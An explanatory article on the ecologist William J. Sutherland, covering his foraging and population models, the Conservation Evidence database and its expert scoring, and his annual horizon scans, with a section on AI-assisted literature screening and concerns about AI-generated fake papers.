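# William J. Sutherland: career, Conservation Evidence, horizon scanning and work on catastrophic risk

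## Education, posts and honours

William J. (Bill) Sutherland (born 1956) is a British ecologist at the University of Cambridge who works on conservation biology, the science of why species and habitats decline and what people can do about it. He held Cambridge's Miriam Rothschild chair in the subject from 2006 to 2023 and founded Conservation Evidence, a free database of studies that test conservation actions. He also developed a widely used method of horizon scanning, a structured search for little-known developments that could become very important.

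Horizon scanning led Sutherland, an ecologist who started out counting birds, into joint work on catastrophic risk with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm worldwide. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. There are no past human extinctions to study, so people who work on such risks rely heavily on expert judgement about what may be coming. Sutherland had spent years working out how to collect that kind of judgement on threats to wildlife.

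### Training and posts

Sutherland was a birdwatcher before he was a scientist. In his acceptance speech for a Japanese environmental prize, which appears in the Expo '90 Foundation's *International Cosmos Prize 2024* (2024), he described a pond that he and some friends found on one of their weekly birdwatching trips. It had newts in it and looked overgrown, so they cleared it to help the newts. He said that everything he has learned since shows that this was disastrous for the newts. He counted the need to be effective as well as well-meaning among the childhood lessons that have stayed with him throughout his life.

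Sutherland took his BSc at the University of East Anglia, in Norwich, from 1974 to 1977. Behavioural ecology (the study of how animals' choices affect their survival and breeding) and modern population ecology (the study of why numbers rise and fall) were both starting to grow quickly. He spent a summer counting migrating birds in Turkey with five other students. At their camp he read Charles Krebs's textbook *Ecology*, and tore his copy in half so that others could read it too. Robert May's *Theoretical Ecology* came out a few months later and, he recalled, "completely inspired me". He then went to Liverpool Polytechnic, now Liverpool John Moores University, for a PhD (1977–80) on oystercatchers (large black-and-white wading birds) and the cockles they eat.

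The most detailed list of his posts is in *William James Sutherland*, his membership entry at Academia Europaea, a European academy that elected him in 2023. He worked in Oxford's zoology department from 1980 to 1982 on a fellowship from the Natural Environment Research Council, a British public funder. After a year as a temporary lecturer at Liverpool University, he returned to East Anglia in 1983 and stayed for 23 years. He started there in environmental sciences as a demonstrator, a junior teaching post, moved to biological sciences in 1985, and became a professor in 1996. He took up the Cambridge chair in 2006 and became a fellow of St Catharine's College in 2008.

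Sutherland is now listed as Research Professor and former Miriam Rothschild Professor in the Department of Zoology's *Prof William Sutherland CBE FRS* (University of Cambridge), an entry that includes papers from 2026. He left the chair in 2023 and became Director of Research in the department, the title given in the Expo '90 Foundation's *The Prizewinner 2024*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *William Sutherland* is out of date and still lists him as Miriam Rothschild Professor. The council list of the Cambridge Conservation Initiative gives the current holder of the chair as Robert Fletcher, who came from the University of Florida in 2024.

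### Predicting populations from the choices of individual birds

Sutherland became known for a method of predicting what will happen to a population from the choices that individual animals make. Oystercatchers suit this method well because they can feed anywhere on a mudflat, some places hold more food than others, and birds that feed close together get in one another's way. Ecologists call this last effect interference. In *Behavioural mechanisms of population regulation in passerines*, Sutherland (1999) defined it as the reversible decline in intake rate that results from the presence of others. It is reversible because a bird's intake recovers once its neighbours leave. Depletion is the removal of the food itself, so it still reduces the intake of a bird that arrives after the others have gone.

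In 1983 Sutherland published *Aggregation and the ideal free distribution*, which put interference into an existing model of where animals settle. The model is "ideal" in that every animal knows how good each patch is, and "free" in that nothing stops it from moving. Suppose that the intake of each bird in patch i is proportional to

Q_i × P_i^(−m)

where Q_i is the density of food, P_i is the number of birds and m is the strength of interference. If m is zero the birds do not affect one another at all, and the larger m is, the more each new arrival costs the rest. Birds keep moving to wherever they would eat faster, and they stop when intake is the same everywhere. Call that common level c. Then in every occupied patch

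Q_i × P_i^(−m) = c, so P_i^m = Q_i / c, so P_i = (Q_i / c)^(1/m).

Since c is the same for all patches, the number of birds in a patch is proportional to Q_i^(1/m).

If one patch has twice the food of another and m is 0.5, the richer patch holds 2^(1/0.5) = 4 times as many birds. Having four times as many birds cuts each bird's intake by a factor of 4^0.5 = 2, which cancels the benefit of the doubled food. With m = 1 the richer patch holds only twice as many birds, and with m = 0.25 it holds sixteen times as many, so animals concentrate more in the best places when interference is weaker.

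DeLong and Vasseur (2011), in *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude*, gathered published estimates of m, the strength of interference, for predators. The median was 0.7, and only one data set was consistent with no interference. At 0.7, twice the food would draw about 2.7 times the animals. The assumption that animals interfere is therefore sound, but the exact form of the equation has weaker support. It implies that the split between patches stays the same however many birds there are, because the total cancels out of the ratio, and field workers can test this. Tregenza and colleagues (1996), in *Interference and the ideal free distribution*, drew attention to that largely ignored prediction when they reviewed five models of this family. They found no strong support for any of the models in the studies done up to then.

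The distribution of birds matters for conservation because losing one patch of habitat affects birds on the others. If a developer builds on part of an estuary, the displaced birds move to the remaining mud. The higher density there increases both interference and depletion, so birds eat less and more of them starve over the winter. Depletion alone can leave little food for extra birds. Sutherland's 1999 paper draws on a review by Paul Dolman, then a doctoral student at East Anglia, which includes silvereyes (small songbirds) that ate between 40% and 67% of the codling moth cocoons available to them.

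Sutherland developed the whole approach in his 1996 book *From Individual Behaviour to Population Ecology*, and in the same year gave a compact formula for migratory species. Sutherland (1996), in *Predicting the consequences of habitat loss for migratory populations*, used two quantities. The first, d′, is how steeply winter deaths per bird rise with density. The second, b′, is how steeply breeding output per bird falls with density. Suppose a species loses a small fraction x of its winter habitat and its numbers eventually settle a fraction y lower. Relative to where it started, winter density is up by about x − y, because there is less room but there are also fewer birds. Deaths per bird therefore rise by d′(x − y). On the breeding grounds, which are untouched, density is down by y, so output per bird rises by b′y. Numbers hold steady once the two changes balance:

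d′(x − y) = b′y, so y/x = d′/(d′ + b′).

For a loss of breeding habitat, the ratio is b′/(b′ + d′). Sutherland took values for the oystercatcher from models based on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose best answer depends on what others choose. With these values, a 1% loss of winter habitat reduces the population by 0.69%, and a 1% loss of breeding habitat reduces it by 0.31%. Crowding in winter therefore hurts this species more than twice as much as crowding in the breeding season. If winter deaths did not depend on density, d′ would be zero and the birds could lose some winter habitat without any lasting fall in numbers.

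Behaviour on the breeding grounds needs its own model, because many birds there hold territories and others do not. Frégate, in the Seychelles, had room for only about eleven territories of the Seychelles magpie robin, and some birds in a population of about twenty did not breed. When conservationists moved these "floaters" to a neighbouring island, they bred. It is harder to explain why some floaters ignore empty but poor territories. Sutherland and Hanna Kokko suggested that these birds are queuing for a good territory, because a bird may benefit more from the chance of getting one later than from taking a poor one now. How choosy a bird should be depends on how choosy the others are, since that sets the length of the queue. There are few floaters if every bird accepts any territory, and also if all of them wait for the best, because the population is then so small. The number of floaters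 peaks at an intermediate level of choosiness, and Kokko and Sutherland found that this same level gives an individual the most offspring over its life.

The argument for this modelling is that it can deal with conditions nobody has seen yet. Sutherland and Norris pointed out in *Behavioural models of population growth rates* that directly measuring how births and deaths respond to density is often extremely difficult, and that the measurements must be repeated if the environment changes. An animal's rule for choosing where to feed should carry over to a changed landscape better than a curve fitted to old counts.

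Wouter Vahl, who did experiments on wading birds in the Netherlands, was not convinced that it does. Vahl (2006), in *Interference Competition among Foraging Waders*, compared red knots with ruddy turnstones and found that interference affected the two species differently. It did not come from food theft, the mechanism researchers had discussed most, in either species. Among captive turnstones, how much a bird suffered depended on its social rank and on whether the food lay in clumps. Vahl concluded that it was premature to apply interference-based models to conservation. This is a serious objection, because if m shifts with the layout of the food, it may well shift in the new conditions that the models are meant to handle. The objection matters less for the habitat-loss formula, which needs only the two slopes and works just as well with slopes from field counts, where these have been obtained.

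### The Cambridge Conservation Initiative and other roles

After moving to Cambridge, Sutherland worked much more on how governments and conservation bodies make decisions. Part of that work involved the Cambridge Conservation Initiative (CCI), a partnership between the university and conservation organisations including BirdLife International, the RSPB (Britain's large bird charity) and the UN Environment Programme's World Conservation Monitoring Centre. Sutherland has described himself as "one of those central to the creation" of the CCI. CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists that gave him its medal in 2024, calls him "integral" to the initiative's establishment.

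Both descriptions seem fair if neither is taken to mean "founder". According to the Cambridge Conservation Initiative's *Our Story*, the partners formed it in 2007, a year after Sutherland arrived, but the groundwork began with the Cambridge Conservation Forum, a local network started in 1998. A working group of Cambridge academics followed soon after. The charity Fauna & Flora International, of which Sutherland was a trustee until 2006, then studied what kept local organisations from working together and found a lack of trust, a lack of money and too few chances to meet. The CCI's collaborative fund, set up in 2009, directly addressed these obstacles. It has paid for more than 60 projects, each of which had to include university staff and people from at least two other partners.

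Sutherland, Mike Rands (the initiative's first executive director), the geographer Bill Adams and the zoologist Andrew Balmford wrote an early article introducing the Cambridge Conservation Initiative (CCI), a University of Cambridge partnership. The article gives Sutherland's work with policy makers on emerging problems, and with practitioners on which solutions are supported by evidence, as examples of what the CCI hoped to do on a larger scale. He chaired the initiative in 2023.

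He was also president of the British Ecological Society, Britain's main learned society for ecologists, from 2013 to 2015. Academia Europaea's *William Sutherland* lists among his outside appointments the science advisory committee of Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, from 2007, and the Lawton Review of England's wildlife network in 2009–10. He was editor-in-chief of the journal *Conservation Letters* from 2007 to 2011.

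### Honours

His honours reflect the change in his work. The Zoological Society of London gave him its Scientific Medal in 1997, the year after his book on behaviour and populations. He became a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE) in 2021 "for services to evidence-based conservation", which means using collected tests of whether conservation actions work to choose between them, an approach modelled on evidence-based medicine. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, elected him a fellow in 2023. In a comment on his election published by Cambridge's Conservation Research Institute, he credited the zoology department and the CCI.

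The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Sutherland an International Honorary Member in evolution and ecology in 2024. The American Philosophical Society's *APS Elects New Members for 2025* (2025) lists him among 38 new members. He was one of three from abroad in the biological sciences, with the Nobel laureate Paul Nurse and the developmental biologist Janet Rossant.

Sutherland's largest award is the 2024 International Cosmos Prize, worth 40 million yen, which he received in Osaka that November. The Expo '90 Foundation chose him from 122 nominations. It praised his theory linking behavioural ecology to population ecology, his work on evidence-based conservation and the Conservation Evidence website, and his annual horizon scans, which it valued for picking up early signs of changes that "may pose a significant threat to human society". The citation, which is not a neutral assessment,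 credits him with coining the term "evidence-based conservation" and revolutionising his field with it. Sutherland gave a more modest account in Osaka, saying that he had heard a colleague mention evidence-based medicine in "a rather boring meeting" in 1998 and saw at once that conservation needed an equivalent.

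## Conservation Evidence: why it was founded and how it works

Early in his career, Sutherland studied populations professionally and did conservation as a hobby in the evenings and at weekends. When he tried to learn more about conservation, he found that practitioners had written down very little of what they knew. So he edited a book, *Managing Habitats for Conservation*, in which experts set out their knowledge. He was dissatisfied with it because, as he explained in his 2024 prize speech, the experts did not link their advice clearly to the science, and "it wasn't clear why they held the views that they did". Readers therefore had no way to check the advice. Sutherland and his friends had been in much the same position when they cleared the newt pond.

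Sutherland's model was evidence-based medicine, which Graham Bentham, a health specialist at the University of East Anglia, mentioned at the 1998 meeting. The approach was still quite new in medicine itself. *Generating, collating and using evidence for conservation* (2020) uses a medical example to show why testing treatments is not enough if nobody collects the results. Until the 1990s, doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of cot death. A review of the studies available in the 1970s could have saved an estimated 60,000 babies.

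Sutherland wrote about a conservation equivalent of evidence-based medicine in *The Conservation Handbook* (2000) and launched the Conservation Evidence website in 2004. The Expo '90 Foundation says he coined "evidence-based conservation", which is plausible given these dates, but others had the same idea. Andrew Pullin and Teri Knight argued in 2001 that conservation should learn from medicine, then wrote *The need for evidence-based conservation* (2004) with Sutherland and Paul Dolman. Since the term only adapts "evidence-based medicine", who used it first matters less than what each of them did next. Pullin promoted systematic reviews, which search exhaustively for evidence on a single question, while Sutherland wanted some evidence on every question a conservationist might ask.

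### From journal to verdict

Systematic reviews are slow and expensive, and conservation has thousands of possible actions. In *Building a tool to overcome barriers in research-implementation spaces*, Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues described how the team deals with this problem. They start with the journals rather than with a question. Staff read the title and abstract of every paper in a journal, usually back to its first issue, and keep those that measure the effect of a conservation action. They file each one by subject, so that a search of a reptile journal for one project also serves the next. This takes a lot of work at the beginning, but nobody has to read the same issue twice. It also finds actions that nobody would have thought to search for.

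The team then takes one subject at a time, such as bats or peatland. An advisory board, typically about a dozen people split fairly evenly between research and practice, helps to list every realistic action that anyone has tried or suggested. The list deliberately separates similar actions, so setting fishing lines from the side of a boat and setting them underwater count as two different ways to avoid catching seabirds. Actions stay on the list even if no one has tested them, so that readers can see where evidence is missing.

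Bat gantries are wires strung high across a road, meant to guide bats over the traffic when a new road cuts through their usual flight path. Builders put up about 15 of them in Britain and continental Europe over roughly a decade. In 2008 a public inquiry asked the bat biologist John Altringham whether such measures worked. He could find no quantitative evidence either way, so he and Anna Berthinussen went out to count bats.

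The team condenses each study into a paragraph of 150 to 200 words, always giving the same kinds of information in the same order. Three of these paragraphs make up the database entry *Install bat gantries or bat bridges as road/railway crossing structures for bats*. In 2010 Berthinussen and Altringham surveyed four gantries in northern England, each ten times for 90 minutes. They counted a bat as using the gantry if it flew within 2 metres of the wires and above traffic height. At most 11% of crossing bats did so, while 17% to 84% crossed underneath at traffic height. In 2014 they tested a different design at two more sites. One of 35 bats used the first gantry, and none used the second.

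In the third study, which looks much more favourable to gantries, Fabien Claireau and colleagues recorded 97 of 180 crossing bats at a temporary gantry in France. However, the gantry was less than 2 metres high, the road was still under construction, and they did not report how high the bats flew. Bats that follow such low wires may well fly into lorries once the road opens.

A panel of academics, practitioners and policy makers then scores the evidence through a Delphi-style process. They score it privately, share their scores and comments anonymously, then score it again privately. This is a form of structured expert elicitation, which means collecting expert judgements through set procedures that limit known biases. Each expert gives three percentages for each action. Effectiveness is how far the action produced the desired result in the studies. Certainty is how confident the expert is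 that this result holds wherever someone might use the action, which depends on how good the studies are and how widely they apply. Harm is the size of any bad effects on the species or habitat in question. After two or three rounds, the team uses the median of each score to assign the action to a category.

The panel had only the two British studies when it scored gantries in *Threat: Transportation and service corridors*, a chapter of the team's regular summary volume. All four actions for getting bats across roads scored zero for harm.

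| Action | Studies | Effectiveness | Certainty | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpasses | 6 | 52% | 50% | Likely to be beneficial |
| Overpasses | 3 | 45% | 42% | Likely to be beneficial |
| Green bridges (planted with vegetation) | 1 | 70% | 27% | Unknown effectiveness |
| Bat gantries | 2 | 2% | 40% | Unlikely to be beneficial |

Green bridges have the highest effectiveness score, because 97% of the bats crossing one British road used the bridge. They still count as "unknown" because the evidence comes from a single bridge. Gantries remain "unlikely to be beneficial" in the current entry, despite the French study.

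Statisticians would normally combine studies by meta-analysis, which pools their results into one average effect. The team uses a panel instead because conservation studies often measure different things. For example, after someone rewets a bog, one researcher may record the return of bog moss and another a fall in tree cover. Both are improvements, but averaging them would be meaningless. Where studies are similar enough, Sutherland and colleagues recommend meta-analysis because it is more robust.

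### Size and use

By 2024 the team had screened 1.6 million papers in 17 languages and summarised more than 8,600 studies, according to Evidence TAP, a Cambridge project that is now extending the approach to other fields. In a spring news update, Conservation Evidence (2026) gave totals of 9,550 studies and 4,120 actions. The University of Cambridge says more than 1.8 million people have used the database.

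The count of actions includes those without any evidence. When the database listed 3,890 actions, only 2,250 had even one study, which left 42% untested. The untested share was higher for bats at first. The 2013 bat synopsis, as the team calls its collected summaries for a subject, listed 78 actions and found no evidence for 48 of them, many in routine use. Knowing where these gaps are is useful, but they limit how much guidance a conservationist can get.

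In *The effect of scientific evidence on conservation practitioners' management decisions*, Walsh, Dicks and Sutherland (2014) tested whether people act differently after reading the summaries. They recruited 92 practitioners who had recently worked on protecting birds from predators and asked them about 28 possible actions. These ranged from removing predatory mammals from islands, which had strong support, to deterring cats with lion dung, which nobody had tested. The practitioners first said which actions they knew and had used, then read the evidence and said whether they were now more or less likely to use each one.

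On average, the 92 participants changed their minds about 45.7% of the actions, and 85 of them did so for at least one. They moved towards actions that the evidence supported and away from those it did not. Participants with more experience in conservation were less likely to change their minds, although they knew no more about the research than newer colleagues.

This is encouraging, but Walsh and colleagues asked people what they intended to do and did not check what they did afterwards. The study had no comparison group. Walsh and colleagues recruited through chains of contacts and warned against generalising from the sample. People who agree to read a long summary of bird research are probably more open to it than most. Some medical studies had stronger designs. In one that Walsh and colleagues describe, doctors who received answers from a library search improved 63% of their decisions,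 compared with 15% for doctors who asked but received nothing.

Practitioners also became less likely to use actions that had no evidence at all. Walsh and colleagues took the overall pattern as a sign that people read the evidence correctly, but an untested action may work well. If readers treat "no evidence" as "does not work", the lack of studies for 42% of actions is a problem for the method as well as for research.

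Wider uptake has been slow. In 2017 Sutherland and his colleague Claire Wordley complained that intuition, anecdote and personal experience were still central to conservation practice, as Mongabay reported in *Conservation community failing to use evidence to make decisions, scientists say*. In 2026 *Conservation is becoming more evidence-based*, published in The Applied Ecologist, reported that the number of job adverts mentioning evidence had risen rapidly, but from such a low base that they were still a small share of the total.

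Sutherland has responded by trying to change institutions as well as individuals. The chapter *Transforming Practice* in his book *Transforming Conservation* (2022) has checklists for everyone from funders to journalists. Organisations can also become "Evidence Champions" by committing to use and produce evidence; 34 had done so by 2025, according to Conservation Evidence. Funders may have the most influence, since they can ask applicants for evidence before awarding a grant and can pay for a test as part of the project. In his speech, Sutherland said practitioners could learn a great deal by testing what they do "but almost never do". He wants conservationists to copy kaizen, Toyota's practice of continual small improvements.

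It remains hard to show how much this work helps wildlife. In a paper mentioned in the team's 2026 update, Nigel Taylor and colleagues describe cases where evidence clearly improved results, but they caution that it does not always do so and that the right amount to spend on it depends on the decision.

### Objections

The team summarises nearly every study that meets its criteria, without formally grading quality. A careless reader may count the studies for and against, which gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Sutherland and colleagues reply that each summary gives the study's design and size and notes serious faults, that the website warns against counting, and that the panel takes quality into account in its certainty score. They concede that the percentages may look more precise than they are. Their defence is reasonable if people read the whole entry, but poor for hurried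 readers who look only at the category.

The entry *Clear vegetation*, for amphibians, shows the risk of relying on the category alone. It is rated "likely to be beneficial", but most of the nine studies concern natterjack toads, which like open ground, and in most of them managers also took other measures, such as digging ponds. The one study of great crested newts followed a site where managers had cleared vegetation on land and in the water and reshaped the ponds. The population held up at first, then fell from 167 newts in 2005 to 10 in 2010, though the study cannot show that clearing caused the fall.

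Coverage is uneven too. In *Conservation evidence is biased but can support decision-making*, González-Suárez and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence for amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals with the threats they face. The most common threats are farming, which affects 34.9% of the 35,128 species, and the exploitation of natural resources, which affects 31.0%. Researchers have tested more actions against common threats than against rare ones. The team described this as encouraging in a post called *We have enough evidence to tackle the most prevalent threats*, but warned that actions which reduce the harm from farming in Europe may not work in Africa, where the species, environment and economy are different.

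The title is therefore an overstatement. Having many studies of a threat doesn't help a manager much if they all come from another continent. The team tries to correct the imbalance by searching journals in other languages and reports not published in journals, including 945 from Scottish Natural Heritage. But these searches can only find tests that someone has carried out and written up. Filling the remaining gaps requires new research in the places that lack it.

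Practitioners have objected that "evidence" should mean more than published studies. The database largely leaves out unpublished experience, indigenous knowledge, qualitative research and detail on social and ethical questions. Sutherland and colleagues answer that experience is hard to collect systematically and prone to biases that outsiders cannot easily assess. They say people should use both experience and the database when making decisions.

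That is a fair description of the database's purpose, but the omission is more serious than it sounds because the harm score covers only harm to the species or habitat under review. A fence that protected nesting birds but shut herders out of their grazing land could score zero. The background notes to an action may mention such harm, but the panel does not take those notes into account.

### Artificial intelligence

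Reading journals by hand is slow, and the team now wants AI to do much of it. Sutherland told an audience in 2024 that AI would change the world "for good and for bad" and that he saw it as central to improving the use of evidence. His group had access to Dawn, then Britain's most powerful AI computer, and was working with Cambridge computer scientists to find, extract and summarise studies. By 2025 the group had agreements with 11 major publishers, and its models had screened about 250 million papers, more than 150 times as many as the team had screened by 2024.

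*AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science* (2025) gives a first measure of how well the automated system works. When the developers compared it with an earlier large review by people, it found 97% of the relevant studies, a measure known as recall. It also found a significant number that the people had missed. Recall does not show how many irrelevant papers the system selected, but that is a less serious error because a person can discard them later.

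The team has also tested whether language models can answer questions from the database. In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) gave a 45-question multiple-choice exam to ten models and to six people who had helped to compile the database. For each question, software searched the database by keyword and by meaning, then gave the models the two most promising pages to read. The best two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, got 44 questions right. The experts averaged just under 43 and typically took more than two minutes per question. The gap is too small to show that the best models were better than the experts, but they did about as well.

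Iyer and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a larger set of 1,867 questions, which nobody had checked by hand. It scored 69.8% from memory, 90.2% with the pages that the software found, and 95.3% when they gave it the correct page. About half of its errors with the software's pages therefore came from the search and not from the model's reading.

These were all models from 2024, and those of late 2026 are far more capable, so the scores are best read as a minimum. The team also warned that general-purpose models are likely to misinform people who use them without a carefully built search system. That was a sound conclusion about the models they tested, but it needs a new test before anyone applies it to current ones. The exam was also easier than real use in one important way, because each question had one correct answer among four options, while a land manager who asks what to do about a declining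 newt population gets no options to choose from.

The Conservation Evidence Copilot, a chat tool for such open questions, is in invitation-only testing, and Sutherland and colleagues have demonstrated the underlying system in Parliament. The Cambridge programme ai@cam, which supports the tool, says in *Conservation Co-pilot* that the main challenge is making sure the AI represents the evidence faithfully.

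AI may also corrupt the literature that the database draws on. In a July 2025 comment in *Nature*, *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, Sutherland, Sam Reynolds, Lynn Dicks, Rebecca Smith and others argued that fake papers written by AI could make evidence reviews unreliable. Reviewers already struggle with ordinary retractions. Most reviews that cite a retracted paper remain uncorrected a year after their authors are told, according to a summary of the comment by Cambridge's Department of Zoology.

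Reynolds and colleagues proposed "living" databases that continuously take in new studies, drop discredited ones and recalculate the results, with people overseeing the process. Madhavapeddy (2025), a computer scientist who works with the team, added in *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* that many linked regional databases would be safer than one large repository that somebody could erase. Both ideas would speed up corrections, but neither would help much until someone notices that a paper is fake.

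Some data on the scale of the problem have since come from medicine. In *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota, reported on an audit of 97.1 million references. The auditors judged 4,046 of them likely to be fake, or about one in 24,000, but the rate had risen twelvefold from 2023 through 2025. A paper with an invented reference may still report real research, so this is only indirect evidence about fake studies. It could take far fewer fake studies to harm conservation than medicine, because so many of conservation's verdicts depend on one or two papers. When the panel scored green bridges for bats, it had only one study, so a single convincing fake would have doubled the evidence.

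## How the horizon scans work

Conservation Evidence relies on studies of actions already tried, so it is little help with problems nobody has met yet. Sutherland began to worry about such problems in 2006, when President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in his State of the Union address and the European Union followed with similar measures. Conservationists had not discussed how biofuels might harm the environment, and the harm only became clear much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, called this a "haunting idea" because they thought conservationists could have foreseen it if they had been looking.

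Andrew Watkinson, a colleague at the University of East Anglia, introduced Sutherland to the term "horizon scanning". Like evidence-based conservation, the practice had a precedent in medicine, where people had been scanning for new technologies for more than a decade. Sutherland and Woodroof (2009), in *The need for environmental horizon scanning*, argued for doing the same for the environment. Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, gave the example of biofuels, which a scan might have identified when researchers developed the technology decades earlier, when farmers first grew the crops commercially, or when politicians began supporting biofuels.

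Sutherland's first scan covered only the United Kingdom. At a two-day workshop, 35 representatives of different organisations chose 25 issues, including nanotechnology and artificial life. The scan appeared online on 20 March 2008, according to the British Ecological Society's *Horizon-Scanning Identifies Future Threats and Opportunities for UK Biodiversity* (2008). The annual global series began with a workshop in Cambridge in September 2009, which produced the scan for 2010.

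### From 96 issues to 15

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the current procedure, a modified Delphi technique. The panel's 26 members were a mix of scientists, practitioners and policy makers. Each submitted two to five issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years and were ideally largely unknown. Members could find these themselves or ask their contacts, and together they consulted about 700 people, which helps the panel find issues its members might miss.

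This produced 96 issues. The organisers dropped six about cuts and shifts in funding, which were already happening and widely discussed, and merged two pairs of duplicates. Each member then privately scored the remaining 88 from 1 to 1,000 on novelty and potential impact. Private scoring makes it harder to follow the lead of a senior or forceful colleague. People also tire towards the end of a long list, so each member received the issues in one of three orders, chosen at random, so that fatigue would not always affect the same issues.

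Members also say whether they have heard of each issue. In *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) report that participants drift towards important but already well-known topics, even when the organisers ask for new ones. In the 2026 scan, three high-ranking issues counted as too familiar because more than 55% of the panel had heard of them. Members could argue for keeping an issue that was too familiar or had ranked too low, and they kept one this way. The shortlist then had 35 issues.

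The organisers then gave each member four or five shortlisted issues to investigate, none of them the member's own. With 26 people and 35 issues, each issue had three or four checkers. They look for evidence for and against an issue, and ask whether it is an old issue under a new name. Wintle and colleagues say the checkers are usually not specialists in the subject, in the hope that they will have fewer preconceptions. The specialists will speak up in the discussion anyway. Members aren't told who proposed each issue, so they can criticise an idea without criticising the person who proposed it.

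The panel met in September 2025, with 23 members in the room and three online. They discussed each issue and scored it again. The organisers converted the scores to ranks and revealed the 15 issues with the best median ranks only at the end, so nobody could adjust later scores to help a favourite. Two submissions turned out to have been written by generative AI. The panel gave them extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final list.

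### Why the panel uses ranks

In 2009 the panel scored issues from 1 to 10 and chose those with the highest mean scores. Sutherland and Ockendon say the organisers later replaced means with medians to reduce bias, and the organisers now convert each person's scores to ranks before combining them. An invented example with three scorers and four issues shows why both changes matter. Each person's ranks are in brackets.

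| Issue | Ann | Ben | Cara | Mean score | Median score | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 620 (1) | 540 (1) | 300 (3) | 487 | 540 | 1 |
| B | 600 (2) | 520 (2) | 400 (2) | 507 | 520 | 2 |
| C | 580 (3) | 500 (4) | 100 (4) | 393 | 500 | 4 |
| D | 560 (4) | 510 (3) | 950 (1) | 673 | 560 | 3 |

Issue D has the highest mean score, although Ann put it last and Ben put it third, because Cara uses far more of the scale than they do and her opinion outweighs theirs. D also has the highest median, because Ann marks so generously that her lowest score is above Ben's highest. Converting the scores to ranks removes both effects, and the issue that two of the three people liked best comes first.

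Ranks don't show how strongly people feel, and Cara may be the only one of the three who understands how serious D is. She can try to persuade the others in the discussion before they score again. If D missed the shortlist, she would first have to argue for adding it.

### What a scan finds

The final list includes both threats and opportunities. One threat in the scan for 2026 is the plastic fibre-optic cable that military drones trail so that the enemy cannot jam their signal. Each drone typically leaves behind 5 to 20 km of cable. There may be 2,900 km of abandoned cable for every kilometre of the front line in Ukraine, enough to kill birds and mammals and block their movements, and it may last for centuries.

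Another issue is the effect of weight-loss drugs on farmland. People who take them seem to eat less beef and processed food, both of which need a lot of land, so widespread use could leave more room for wildlife. Nobody has yet documented this change in land use. A third is "mirror life", meaning cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Such cells might evade immune systems and antimicrobial drugs, with severe consequences if they escaped. Nobody has made one, and it is uncertain whether anyone can.

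Sutherland and Ockendon say the best issues tend to be specific, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, because people have often heard of the vaguer ones and find them hard to act on.

### The track record

In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) examined how many of the 15 issues from the 2009 workshop had turned out to matter. They wrote a short review of each issue, counted its mentions in scientific papers and the news before and after the scan, and used a Delphi-style process to score how far its importance had changed.

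Five of the 15 issues had become much more important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. Changes in denitrifying bacteria, which normally remove surplus nitrogen from coastal waters, were among these last four. Sutherland and Ockendon's summary that "almost all" of the issues had increased in importance is rather generous, since 11 had, but that is still a good result given that the panel picked the issues partly because they were obscure.

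The 15 issues were obscure in 2010, when the team first asked conservation organisations about them. Wintle and colleagues report that 77% had not heard of microplastics and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. The survey covered only 12 organisations, so one answer changes these figures by about eight percentage points. When the team asked again in 2018, more of the organisations were working on nine of the issues and fewer were working on the other six.

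The review has two weaknesses. Eight of its nine authors had also written the original scan, so they were largely assessing their own work. It also followed only the issues that the panel chose, and did not look systematically for important developments that nobody had proposed. The 2009 panel started with 61 issues, and if the 46 it rejected proved as important over the next decade as the 15 it chose, the scoring and discussion added little. Wintle and colleagues agree that somebody should study the developments that nobody proposed.

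Each annual paper now looks back at some of the issues from ten years before. The scan for 2026 returned to six of the 15 issues in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016* (Ockendon, Broad and colleagues, 2015). One was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, which an international agreement now prevents for at least 16 years from 2021. Successes like this make it hard to judge a scan by counting how many of its threats materialised, because a threat that people deal with in time looks the same afterwards as one that was never serious.

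Another was artificial superintelligence, which the paper says has developed rapidly. Most of its evidence, however, concerns AI tools for jobs such as identifying species and analysing recordings, which are important for conservation but are not superintelligence. Looking back at six issues out of 15 is also a weaker test than the 2019 review, which followed every issue.

### Who takes part, and does it matter?

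A scan can only find what its participants and their contacts know about. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that such scans reflect the biases of the people involved, that scholars may be over-represented and that language can exclude others. Sutherland and Ockendon had particular trouble finding people who understood new technology well.

The 2019 review found little evidence that participants' expertise influenced which topics came up over ten years of scans. This is somewhat reassuring, but a panel can also be narrow geographically. The scan for 2026 has 26 authors, of whom 19 give a British address first and none gives an address in Africa or Asia. The wider consultation only partly makes up for this. Just over 10% of the roughly 700 people consulted came from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, although much of the world's wildlife lives outside those places.

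The scans also give no probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether a scan was wrong. If a panel gave ten issues a 70% chance each of becoming important, readers could check whether about seven did. Sutherland and colleagues have said since the first global scan that they are not trying to predict the future. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) likewise describes the aim as preparedness rather than accuracy. That aim is reasonable, because an unlikely threat can be worth preparing for. But preparation costs money, and an organisation that cannot prepare for all 15 issues needs some idea of which are likely. For this reason, Wintle and colleagues recommend following a scan with forecasts and further research.

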